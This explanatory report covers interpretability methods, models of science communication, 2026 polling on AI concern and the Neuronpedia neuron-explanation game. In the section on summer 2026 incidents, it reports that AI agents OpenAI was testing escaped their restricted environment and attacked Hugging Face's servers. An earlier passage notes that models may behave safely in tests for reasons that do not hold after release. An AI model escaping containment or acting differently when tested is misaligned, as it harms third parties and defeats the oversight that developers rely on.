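# Public engagement with AI safety and interpretability research through tools and media for non-experts

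## What interpretability researchers examine, and what public engagement can mean

AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. Specialists do most of the work in both fields, but some researchers, designers, video makers and campaigners want to involve non-experts, meaning people with no training in machine learning. They have built games, browser tools and chat windows that display part of a model's internal state, and they have run advertising campaigns, petitions and public consultations. "Public engagement" is the usual term for all of this, and it loosely covers any activity that informs people outside a field, gathers their views, or gives them a part in its work or decisions.

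### One sentence inside a language model

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Given the words "The Colosseum is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Rome". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for beginners, uses this sentence as its running example, which is short enough to trace through the whole model.

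The model first splits the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um". If each of the six short words is one token, the whole prompt has ten tokens.

The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The activations for this short prompt would fill a table with ten rows, one for each token, and one column for each layer. Llama-3.1-405B, a larger relative, has 126 layers, so its table would have 1,260 cells, each holding thousands of numbers.

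Within a layer, each position first draws on information from earlier positions, in a step that engineers call attention. A second component then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The computation at "um" can therefore depend on the first pieces of "Colosseum" but not on "city", while the computation at "of", the last row in the table, can depend on the entire prompt.

After the final layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If *h* is the final activation at some position and *W* is the table of weights used to compute the scores, the probabilities are softmax(*Wh*), leaving out a rescaling step. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In the row for "of", "Rome" has the highest probability.

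The same calculation runs at every position, so the model also makes a prediction after "The" and another after "um", though a chat window doesn't show them. To produce the next token, the software appends "Rome" to the prompt and runs the model again. Each run uses only the text so far and the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training.

### Neurons, features and probes

To find where in those 1,260 cells "Rome" came from, researchers could start with the neuron, a single unit in the network whose activation rises for some inputs and not for others. Suppose the value of one neuron jumps whenever a text mentions an ancient building. Tests on more text may show that it also responds to cooking recipes, so the label "ancient buildings" would be incomplete. Researchers have repeatedly found such mixed neurons in artificial networks and in brains, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025)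 recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Going through a model unit by unit is therefore a poor way to understand it.

Many researchers instead look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. An activation made of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the direction for "Roman antiquity" might be a particular mixture of those numbers (a little of the first, a lot of the ninetieth, minus some of the next), none of which means much on its own. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If only a few features are active at any moment, a model could represent many more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this idea, which is still unproven, the superposition hypothesis.

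A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features without deciding beforehand what they should be. It is a second, much smaller network with two layers, which a researcher trains on the activations of the model under study. The first layer turns an activation into a very long list of values, nearly all of them zero. The second tries to rebuild the original activation from the few values that remain. Training pushes down the error in the rebuilt copy while keeping the number of non-zero values small. Given the activation at "um", an autoencoder might switch on three entries out of many thousands. A researcher would then look up other texts that switch on the same entries and might label them "famous landmark", "Italy" and "last piece of a split word". (These labels are invented too, but real ones come about in much this way: somebody looks at examples and makes a guess.)

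A researcher building a probe starts from a concept, such as "this text concerns Italy". The researcher collects passages, labels each one yes or no, records the model's activations on them, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe labels the Colosseum prompt yes, even though the word "Italy" never occurs in it, the activations probably contain that information in some form. Probes can find only concepts that researchers thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can also succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, so a working probe does not establish that the model uses the information. They recommend treating the result as a hypothesis for further tests.

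The methods described so far read a model's state without altering its answer, as does the logit lens, which translates intermediate states into the tokens they come closest to. To learn what a model relies on, researchers change an activation and see whether the output changes. In one example of this technique, called activation patching, Lincroft and colleagues ran "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" through the 70B model, copied one activation from layer 20, and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer, in the row for "um". The model then answered "Paris". This supports only the narrow claim that copying this one activation was enough to switch the answer for this pair of prompts, not that the model stores its knowledge of geography in layer 20. Another technique, steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way.

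### Why researchers want to look inside

AI safety researchers are concerned about harms ranging from criminal misuse to systems that act against their developers' wishes and that nobody can any longer correct. Testing a model from the outside offers limited protection against these harms. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind the abilities it produces. A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them up. Such a model would do very well on anglers' photographs, and nobody would notice the problem until they tested it on a picture of a fish in water. Similarly, a model could behave safely in tests for reasons that will not hold after release. If researchers could reliably read a model's internal computation,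 they could watch for signs of dangerous reasoning, predict what the model will do in new situations, and perhaps repair the mechanism itself. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, argues for this work as a precaution, since advanced AI might turn out to be benign on its own but there is no benefit in assuming so.

Researchers cannot currently interpret a model's internal workings reliably. Lin calls interpretability "an unsolved problem", and the review by Sharkey and colleagues, whose contributors include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, discusses the difficulties at length. In one experiment it describes, researchers placed a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries inside GPT-4, so that the model had to continue from the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations instead of the originals. The model's accuracy at predicting text fell to the level expected of a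 model trained with a tenth of the computing power, which shows that the autoencoder had failed to capture information the model was using.

Other difficulties are conceptual. The field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. An account of how a model performs a task may fit its average behaviour but not individual cases, and researchers have tended to pick tasks that are simple to study. As of January 2025, when the review came out, interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in fair comparisons with other ways of reaching the same practical goal. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed, is hard to ensure even for experts with time to check. Non-experts are in a worse position, because the label "Italy" on a screen looks like an instrument reading when it is closer to a researcher's best guess.

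### Three models of public engagement

Scientists were arguing about how to deal with the public long before language models existed. Science communication researchers commonly distinguish three approaches, and two British reports mark the shifts in opinion from each to the next.

The earlier report, *The public understanding of science* (Bodmer, 1985), was written by a group that Sir Walter Bodmer chaired for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. It concluded that everyone should have some understanding of science because this would help them make decisions. It also called for more science in the media and, in a line that Jane Gregory quotes, declared that "scientists must learn to communicate to the public" and consider this a duty. In this view, knowledge passes only from those who have it to those who lack it, and critics came to call this the deficit model. They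 objected less to supplying information than to two assumptions that often came with it: that the public's main characteristic is ignorance, and that people who learn more about a science will come to support it.

UKRI's *Science and society 20 years on* recalls that controversies over mad cow disease and genetically modified crops had damaged the authority of British science by 2000. By then a House of Lords committee had investigated the problem, and its chair, Lord Jenkin, summarised the report in a Lords debate (2001). The committee had found that the public had a clear appetite for popular science but was widely sceptical of what scientists said. It wanted to replace one-way instruction with "a new mood of dialogue", in which scientists would listen as well as inform. Jenkin read out a passage that applies to AI with little change. In it, the committee argued that when people react badly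 to an expert's assertion, scientists may think they are hostile to science, when in fact they dislike having a question about values reduced to a technical one.

The third model is participation, which *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models* (Trench, 2008) defined as communication among diverse groups on the basis that all can contribute and all have a stake in the outcome. Participants help to set the agenda, whereas in a dialogue the scientists may still decide it.

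A company that plans to fit its chatbot with a probe to estimate each user's age could engage the public in three ways. It could inform people by publishing a clear account of what the probe does and how often it errs. It could hold a dialogue by asking users what they think and adjusting the design in response. Or it could invite participation by letting users share in deciding whether the chatbot should have the probe.

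Trench argues that some of what is called "dialogue" is still the old one-way model with a feedback loop added, because organisers listen in order to aim the next message better. He also distinguishes consultation, which has a restricted agenda and a deadline, from engagement in a stricter sense, where the agenda can change along the way. But he does not rank the three models, and expects all of them to remain useful in particular circumstances. *Public engagement for inclusive and sustainable governance of climate interventions* describes typologies by other scholars that do grade public involvement, from information to empowerment. Trench's looser scheme seems to describe actual practice better. Metcalfe, in *Comparing science communication theory with participatory practice*, examined a programme that brought Australian farmers and climate scientists together from 2009 to 2016 and found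 a mixture of all three models. The two groups seemed to come for both information and discussion, and trust between them grew out of taking part over a long period.

Sources disagree about how far practice has moved towards two-way engagement. The Royal Society's *Science for society* (2026), which returned to Bodmer's subject after forty years, describes a dramatic shift but concedes that many of the problems of 1985 still feel relevant. Trench had already argued that accounts of a wholesale change described what ought to happen more than what had happened. Genomics gives some support to Trench's doubts. *Public engagement with genomics* reports that familiarity with the science and trust in it remain low among representative British audiences, after more than 30 years of programmes that professed to favour dialogue. The low figures could mean that the dialogue was seldom genuine, or that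 dialogue does less for trust than its advocates hope. People also still want plain information. In a 2025 survey that the Royal Society cites, three-fifths of respondents felt that they heard too little about science.

Trench's definition leaves out a kind of participation that can occur in AI research. Volunteers can contribute labour to a project, by describing neurons or looking for a chatbot's faults, without any say in what the project is for. A large number of contributors therefore doesn't show that anyone has shared power over decisions with them.

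Who takes part also matters. The Royal Society says the public "is not one uniform group of people", and *Engaging publics in science a practical typology* distinguishes volunteers, representative samples, stakeholders and communities. People who seek out a game about neurons are volunteers, so what they enjoy or learn is weak evidence about the wider population.

### Four outcomes

An engagement project can have four easily confused effects. Attention is the easiest to count and includes watching, clicking, playing or signing. Understanding means that someone can correctly explain how a thing works or predict what it will do. This has to be tested, because people can think they understand when they don't. Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. A display that raises everyone's confidence in a chatbot's good and bad answers alike does not improve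 calibration. Influence on decisions means that a company, legislature or research group does something it would not otherwise have done.

Neuronpedia, the website Lin writes about, had one of these without much of the others. Soon after the site launched in 2023, the team began asking visitors to explain what individual neurons respond to, and the experiment grew into a game with leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The game held people's attention and produced useful work, but the scores rated explanations of single neurons and didn't measure how well players understood language models. Despite this participation, the team shut the game down in early 2024 because it served only one facet of one research question, and turned to building tools for researchers.

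## What keeps people from engaging with AI safety

Few people will ever look for a game about neurons, but many more are uneasy about AI. In 2026 surveys, majorities of Americans say it is advancing too fast. Yet hardly anyone names AI when pollsters ask what matters most. Researchers who want people to understand AI and advocates who want them to act on its risks both face this gap between concern and priority.

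### Many people worry about AI, but few put it first

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 63% thought the technology was moving too fast (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). A later poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found almost the same share (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A YouGov poll for *The Economist* (2026) found a higher share in early May, but it had fallen in another YouGov poll (2026) three weeks later.

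| Poll of US adults | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% (not sure) |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | published October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Some of this variation probably comes from the answer options. The early May percentages add up to 100, so YouGov apparently didn't offer a "not sure" option. Three weeks later they add up to 88, and most of the remaining 12% probably chose "not sure." Opinion may not have changed between the two polls.

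Since 2021, Pew has also asked more broadly how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in late June 2026 and found that 52% felt more concerned than excited, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt equally concerned and excited. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows one large jump in the share who felt more concerned, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and little change since.

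Few Americans name technology as the country's most important problem. Gallup regularly asks them an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026), and sorts the answers into categories. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the category "advancement of computers/technology" stayed at 1% or less in every month from April to September 2026. AI has no category of its own, so an answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" could have been counted under unemployment.

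The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, while 6% listed AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves roughly 2% who thought it likely and included AI. So about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These estimates are rough because the poll figures are rounded, and the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%. Even so, believing that AI will probably cause human extinction seems to have had little effect on how voters ranked AI as an issue.

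AI seems a much higher priority when polls ask about it directly. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News in May 2026 that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But respondents can call every problem urgent, whereas a question asking for their top two forces a choice. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans in January, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance over the year than any other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* drew a more dramatic claim from the same firm's polling, that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, though AI could rank above all three and still be low on the list.

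Concern about AI extends beyond the United States. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports on a September 2026 survey that the polling company Public First ran for Politico, with more than 2,000 respondents each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. In each country, between 45% and 51% wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI, and between 31% and 40% wanted to carry on.

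In November 2024, the research institute NatCen surveyed 3,513 people in Britain for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. Greenberg reports in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

### Who commissions the polls

Pew, Gallup and the universities run their own surveys, and news organisations commissioned many of the others. But some polling comes from groups that want a particular policy. In an early example, YouGov surveyed 1,001 US voters in 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a national survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life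 Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

Advocates' polls don't seem to exaggerate public concern about the pace of AI. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast, about the same share as Pew found among Americans. But the campaign is less careful in describing its results. It says in its summary that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, although the figure printed beside that claim is 46%.

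### Barriers with survey evidence behind them

None of these pollsters followed worried people to see what they did next. Their surveys can therefore identify conditions that plausibly keep people from engaging, but cannot prove that those conditions have this effect.

Most US adults have heard about AI, so a lack of awareness probably isn't what keeps them from engaging with AI safety. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 76% said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. Narrative Strategies (2026), a consultancy, asked 1,033 registered voters in June what they had heard about recently, and about 48% said they had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. But both surveys rely on people's own reports of exposure, and someone can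 hear about AI every day without knowing how a model works or why researchers find it hard to control.

**Everyday concerns** are a much more likely reason people don't engage with AI safety. In CBS News (2026) exit polls for the 2026 midterm elections, voters choosing their most important issue from a list picked the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy. Gallup's study of 107 countries, *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), concluded that day-to-day experience shapes people's national concerns more than external indicators alone.

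Catastrophic risk also competes for attention with everything else people dislike about AI. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. YouGov found a similar order in March, in *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. In that poll, 84% worried about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but 41% worried that a technology would end the human race. Hacking is also an AI safety problem, so people seem to worry more about familiar harms than unfamiliar ones, whether or not those harms fall under AI safety.

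Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. A change in who answered can't explain the rise in opposition, because most respondents took part both times and their individual answers shifted by about as much as the totals. Household bills may be part of the reason. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses.

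People may expect AI to cause harm without expecting it to affect them. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Yet 69% of employed Americans were not especially worried about losing their own, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. People can presumably think the same way about human extinction, since they do so even about unemployment, which they have seen happen to others.

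**Distrust** of companies and government is also well documented. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to the Bentley University–Gallup results in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. CBS's *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports on a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults. Large majorities thought that AI companies promote the technology to gain more power and to replace workers, and two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use.

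People also disagree about who should oversee AI. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress.

The effect of this distrust on engagement is less clear. Distrust often accompanies a demand for rules, since 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. But people who expect the government to fail have less reason to write to a representative, and people who think AI companies are after power may hear a chief executive's warning as a boast about the product. Both effects are plausible, but the polls did not test either.

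### Barriers that rest on anecdote or assertion

The evidence for the remaining barriers is much weaker. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, names two in an article on what ordinary people can do about AI. It claims that many people fear an AI catastrophe "yet feel powerless to make a difference", and it offers a list of actions, assuming readers lack one. It also argues that most people already want AI developed more carefully but don't yet consider this extremely important. The polls support this second claim, but the article gives no evidence that people feel powerless.

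Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* article, expresses a feeling of **powerlessness**. He worries about self-driving trucks taking his job and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One man's remark isn't evidence of how common the feeling is. Low confidence in government is similar, but a person can doubt Congress and still feel able to do something, such as refusing to use a chatbot. Some people do refuse AI tools. RAi UK (2026) and King's Digital Future Institute commissioned a survey of 2,055 British adults in June that covered where people limit or reject them. Refusing a tool is engagement of a sort, although it gives the person no say in how developers build the next one.

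80,000 Hours addresses the lack of **an obvious thing to do** by recommending that people talk candidly to friends and colleagues, post on social media, and write to, call or visit elected representatives. It cites surveys of US congressional staff in which over 90% said that a visit or personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member, and it warns that form letters count for much less. Most adults presumably already know they can contact a politician, so the obstacle may be that they doubt it would work or have other things to write about. A pollster could separate these explanations by asking worried people whether they can name an action, expect it to have any effect, and have time for it. Data centres may be easier to act on, because neighbours can object to a building proposed for a specific place.

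**Technical vocabulary** is probably another obstacle, but polls provide little evidence about it because pollsters avoid technical terms. When AP-NORC asked about government priorities, about eight in ten Americans said keeping AI "under human control" was extremely or very important. People evidently don't need the field's terms to have a view on its central aim. The terms probably matter more when a curious person opens an interpretability tool and sees "sparse autoencoder".

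The nearest survey evidence on jargon concerns familiarity with AI in general. In Annenberg's spring survey, 31% of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure how it would affect government services, compared with 11% of heavy users. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a point of reaching people with low digital skills, whom surveys tend to miss, in its survey with the Turing institute, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). If jargon does keep people from engaging, those with low digital skills are probably among the first affected.

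**Science fiction** seems to have helped Theusch picture the danger of AI rather than dismiss it, despite the genre's reputation for making AI risk sound silly. He brought up *The Terminator* himself (the article mentions no prompt) and added that "people relate to that". Polls offer weak evidence that films haven't made the idea ridiculous to nearly everyone, since a third of Americans rate the risk of extinction as high. Some of those answers may come from the films themselves.

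The polls above measure trust in companies and government, but not **distrust of advocates**. The Pulse of NH reports that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", but doesn't say how many people agree with him. 80,000 Hours alleges that somebody is funding networks of fake accounts to make opposition to regulation look popular, but admits that it doesn't know who.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change opinion?

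In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed slowing development of the most advanced AI. These events should have been a good test of whether news alone can lead people who are concerned about AI to treat it as a priority.

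Gallup's open question allows the cleanest comparison because Gallup asked it both before and after. Technology stayed at 1% or less throughout. Views on pace also seem to have changed little. AP-NORC found 64% in October and Pew found 63% in February, although the two organisations gave respondents different answer options.

YouGov's results suggest that worry did grow in some groups. In its poll of 18–21 September, published as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, YouGov compared September's answers with those from 2023. Concern that AI would end humanity had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Because those polls were three years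 apart, they don't show how much of the increase happened over the summer. The incidents and the executives' warnings also came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

The poll questions differ too much to establish a trend, so the rise from The Argument's 27% in early June to 63% in mid-September isn't evidence of a surge. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) reported the later figure as the share of Americans who saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity. It includes 26% who called the risk moderate. Without them it falls to 37%, which is close to the 33% who told ABC's pollsters in October that the risk was high.

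Salience can change quickly when people feel the consequences of an event. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports on polls that let respondents list up to five problems for the government to work on. Only 2% named abortion and women's rights in 2020, before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, compared with 16% at the end of 2024 and 4% a year later. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, expects something similar with AI, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that it will take a crisis. 80,000 Hours also predicts sudden jumps in concern after future incidents. An attack on a company that most people have probably never dealt with may have been too remote for them to feel its consequences.

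### The case for staying out of it

Low public engagement with AI safety can be a reasonable choice, although advocates usually treat it as a problem to solve. Non-experts have no way to check claims about what future AI systems will do, and even the researchers who study models from the inside cannot yet interpret them reliably. By contrast, people can judge the cost of living from their own experience. In the midterm exit polls, about one voter in five said that inflation had caused their family severe hardship, and it would be reasonable for those voters to rank prices above AI.

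Many people also see benefits in AI that they don't want to lose. In September, CBS's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few wanted development to stop completely. They expected medical breakthroughs and thought the country needed AI to compete. Someone with these views might well want a careful regulator to handle AI safety without getting involved themselves, as most passengers leave aircraft maintenance to the aviation authorities.

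This defence is weaker for the 27% of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely. Uncertainty can't be their reason, and extinction would be worse than any rise in electricity bills. Either they think nothing can be done, or they believe it less firmly than their answer suggests. Ticking "likely" in a survey commits them to nothing, and Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, cautioned that opinion on AI is still forming. Jain's own explanation is that the danger "stays theoretical" until people see its effects in their lives.

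People who leave the matter to a regulator also assume that there will be one. 80,000 Hours concedes that each person has only a modest effect but argues that politicians respond to what voters care about most, so an issue on which everyone mildly agrees can lead to no action. Britain offers some evidence for this. In a December 2025 poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute, 89% of respondents backed an independent AI regulator, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. By the time of the poll, the government was choosing lighter regulation than it had once planned, as the institute's Imogen Parker (2025) wrote in *Great (public) expectations*.

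## A game in which players explain neurons

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the Neuronpedia game in three weeks in the summer of 2023. It let people with no technical training do part of an interpretability researcher's job. In his launch post, Lin imagined millions of people playing daily, as they do Wordle, and thousands of them going on to work on AI safety in other ways. He at first posted the game only on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and asked readers not to share it elsewhere yet.

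### One round

Each round showed the player one neuron from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It also showed the texts that had activated the neuron most strongly. Lin called the neuron a puzzle and the texts its clues. The screen included existing explanations, many of them written by GPT-4. The player could vote for an existing explanation, write a new one or skip the neuron.

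If the clues were "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", and GPT-4 had suggested "words about pets", a player might type "'cat' after a colour". The site scored the new explanation immediately and showed whether it beat the best score so far. An advanced mode let players enter their own text to see whether the neuron responded to it.

Real neurons were rarely that easy to explain. In comments on Neuronpedia, one player could not work out why a neuron reacted to full stops, and another wondered what "shalt thou" had in common with "comes". One early player advised others to look for specific words or phrases, because GPT-4's explanations tended to name vague topics or sentiments.

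By version 1.0, which Lin announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Neuronpedia had become a role-playing game with pixel art, potions and colourful hats. In a new mode called Dig, players checked whether explanations were accurate and earned bones to spend in the shop.

### How the automatic score works

The score came from OpenAI research. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations and needed a way to grade them in bulk. William Saunders, who came up with the grading method, also gave Lin informal advice after 80,000 Hours introduced them.

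Under this method, an explanation is good if somebody who has read nothing else about the neuron could predict when it will activate. A language model, called the simulator, makes that prediction. It receives the explanation and a text and estimates the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. (Each estimate is an average of the eleven possible levels, weighted by the probability that the simulator gives each one.) A program then calculates the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. If *a* is the real activation at a token, *p* is the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages over the text, the score is

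*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means they barely track it. The score depends only on the pattern, so a simulator that predicts half the true activation everywhere still scores 1.

Take an invented neuron that responds strongly to "cat" after a colour and weakly to "cat" elsewhere, and a text of five tokens:

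| | Black | cat | meets | another | cat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "the word 'cat'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Predicted from "'cat' after a colour" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

For "the word 'cat'", the top of the fraction is 72 and the bottom is √(75.2 × 120), or about 95, which gives 0.76. For "'cat' after a colour", the figures are 76 and √(75.2 × 80), or about 77.6, which gives 0.98. The more precise explanation scores higher because the text includes a cat with no colour in front of it.

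The strongest clues for this neuron would probably not include "cat" without a colour before it. In "The black cat slept soundly", the real activations might be 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, and "the word 'cat'" would predict them perfectly. If the simulator applied "'cat' after a colour" slightly inaccurately and gave "black" a 5, that better explanation would score only 0.88. Lin said the scoring often ignored context, so "the word 'cat'" could beat an explanation that mentioned the colour, and described this as one of the game's most significant flaws. Adding some random texts, as OpenAI did for some of its scores, penalises very broad explanations, but few random texts will contain "cat" without a colour before it.

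GPT-4's own explanations set a low bar. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had explained all 307,200 neurons in a larger version of GPT-2, and that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, reached 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the average for one layer as 0.147. They also note that the researchers found that people preferred the explanations that scored well. The score therefore isn't arbitrary, although critics they cite found that many of the best-scoring explanations were extremely vague.

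### What got in the players' way

Each score cost about $0.24, which Lin paid himself. He limited players to three new explanations a day and soon raised the limit to ten. A million players using all ten would have cost him $2.4 million a day. Some players offered to continue without scores, and one suggested scoring only explanations that other players had voted for.

The early version also required a GitHub account, which non-programmers tend not to have. One visitor solved the first puzzle, reached the login page and left. Another logged in and found that the site hadn't saved his answer. Lin later added logins through email, Apple and Google. The clues could also put people off, since many came from text scraped from the web, including what looked like erotica. Almost every neuron had at least one explicit-looking clue, so Lin couldn't leave those neurons out and instead gave players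 a setting that hid the individual texts.

The most serious complaint was that many neurons had several unrelated meanings. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose data Lin had used, called this the core problem and asked for a button to mark a neuron as a mess. Lin considered encouraging answers such as "cat or tomato or purple", but thought these could become unwieldy for a neuron with four or five meanings. The game's clues showed only the words that activated a neuron, and another researcher doubted that this was enough even in simpler cases, because two neurons can activate on similar words and do completely different things in the network.

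Several players worried that seeing other people's answers would bias their own, and one avoided looking at them until he had formed an opinion. Lin kept the answers visible because he expected that hiding them would produce near-duplicates, such as "banana" and "bananas", which could split the vote and let a different answer, such as "cherry", win.

Players also earned a point for skipping, and one player said this made points feel meaningless. Lin replied that if only votes earned points, people would vote for bad explanations. He was probably right, but letting players skip without giving a reason wasted information, because the neuron might have had too many meanings or the player might have been bored. Wordle avoids these problems because each puzzle has a right answer. Lin acknowledged that a neuron may not have one and that players could find the scoring unfair as a result.

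### What beating GPT-4 half the time means

By version 1.0, players had submitted over 3,000 explanations, more than half of which beat GPT-4's. The share was still about half in the final count of over 10,000. (A progress update on the project's funding page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, puts the total at about 20,000, perhaps because it counts explanations from other sources.)

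Beating GPT-4 half the time is less impressive than it sounds, because players who were only as good as GPT-4 would come out ahead about that often by chance. The players also had an advantage. They could read GPT-4's explanation first and vote for it if they liked it, so they probably wrote new explanations mainly for neurons that GPT-4 had explained badly. Typical scores were also so low that a win could mean 0.20 against 0.15.

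A model also did the scoring, so a higher score means the simulator made better predictions from the player's words. The words weren't necessarily true or helpful to a human reader. Dig mode could have provided a check, and players had verified over 2,000 explanations by version 1.0, but Lin hadn't yet found time to include their verdicts in the score.

The result does show that players' explanations were useful alongside GPT-4's, since keeping the higher-scoring explanation for each neuron would have produced a better set of labels. OpenAI likewise found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people it had hired. There is much less evidence about the public-engagement half of Lin's plan. Neuronpedia counted explanations, votes and verifications, but these counts don't show how many players had no technical training. Lin told a funder that the game could direct people's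 energy into AI safety "even if they don't realize they're doing it".

### Why the game closed

Lin closed the game in early 2024, saying it served too narrow a research question. The research was also moving away from the game. His launch post had listed the possibility that neurons might be the wrong unit to explain as one way the project could fail, and within months of the launch researchers were turning to features from sparse autoencoders. Lin added some of these to the game, then worked with the researcher Joseph Bloom to upload about 295,000 more, all from GPT-2 small. At their previous rate, players would have needed roughly fifteen years or more to write one explanation for each.

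According to Lin, the hope was also to automate the players' task by using their explanations to build models that could explain neurons accurately. One visitor to the funding page, who had enjoyed playing enough to ask for a subscription, wondered why the network couldn't generate the explanations itself. Lin answered that GPT-4 already did, but not very well.

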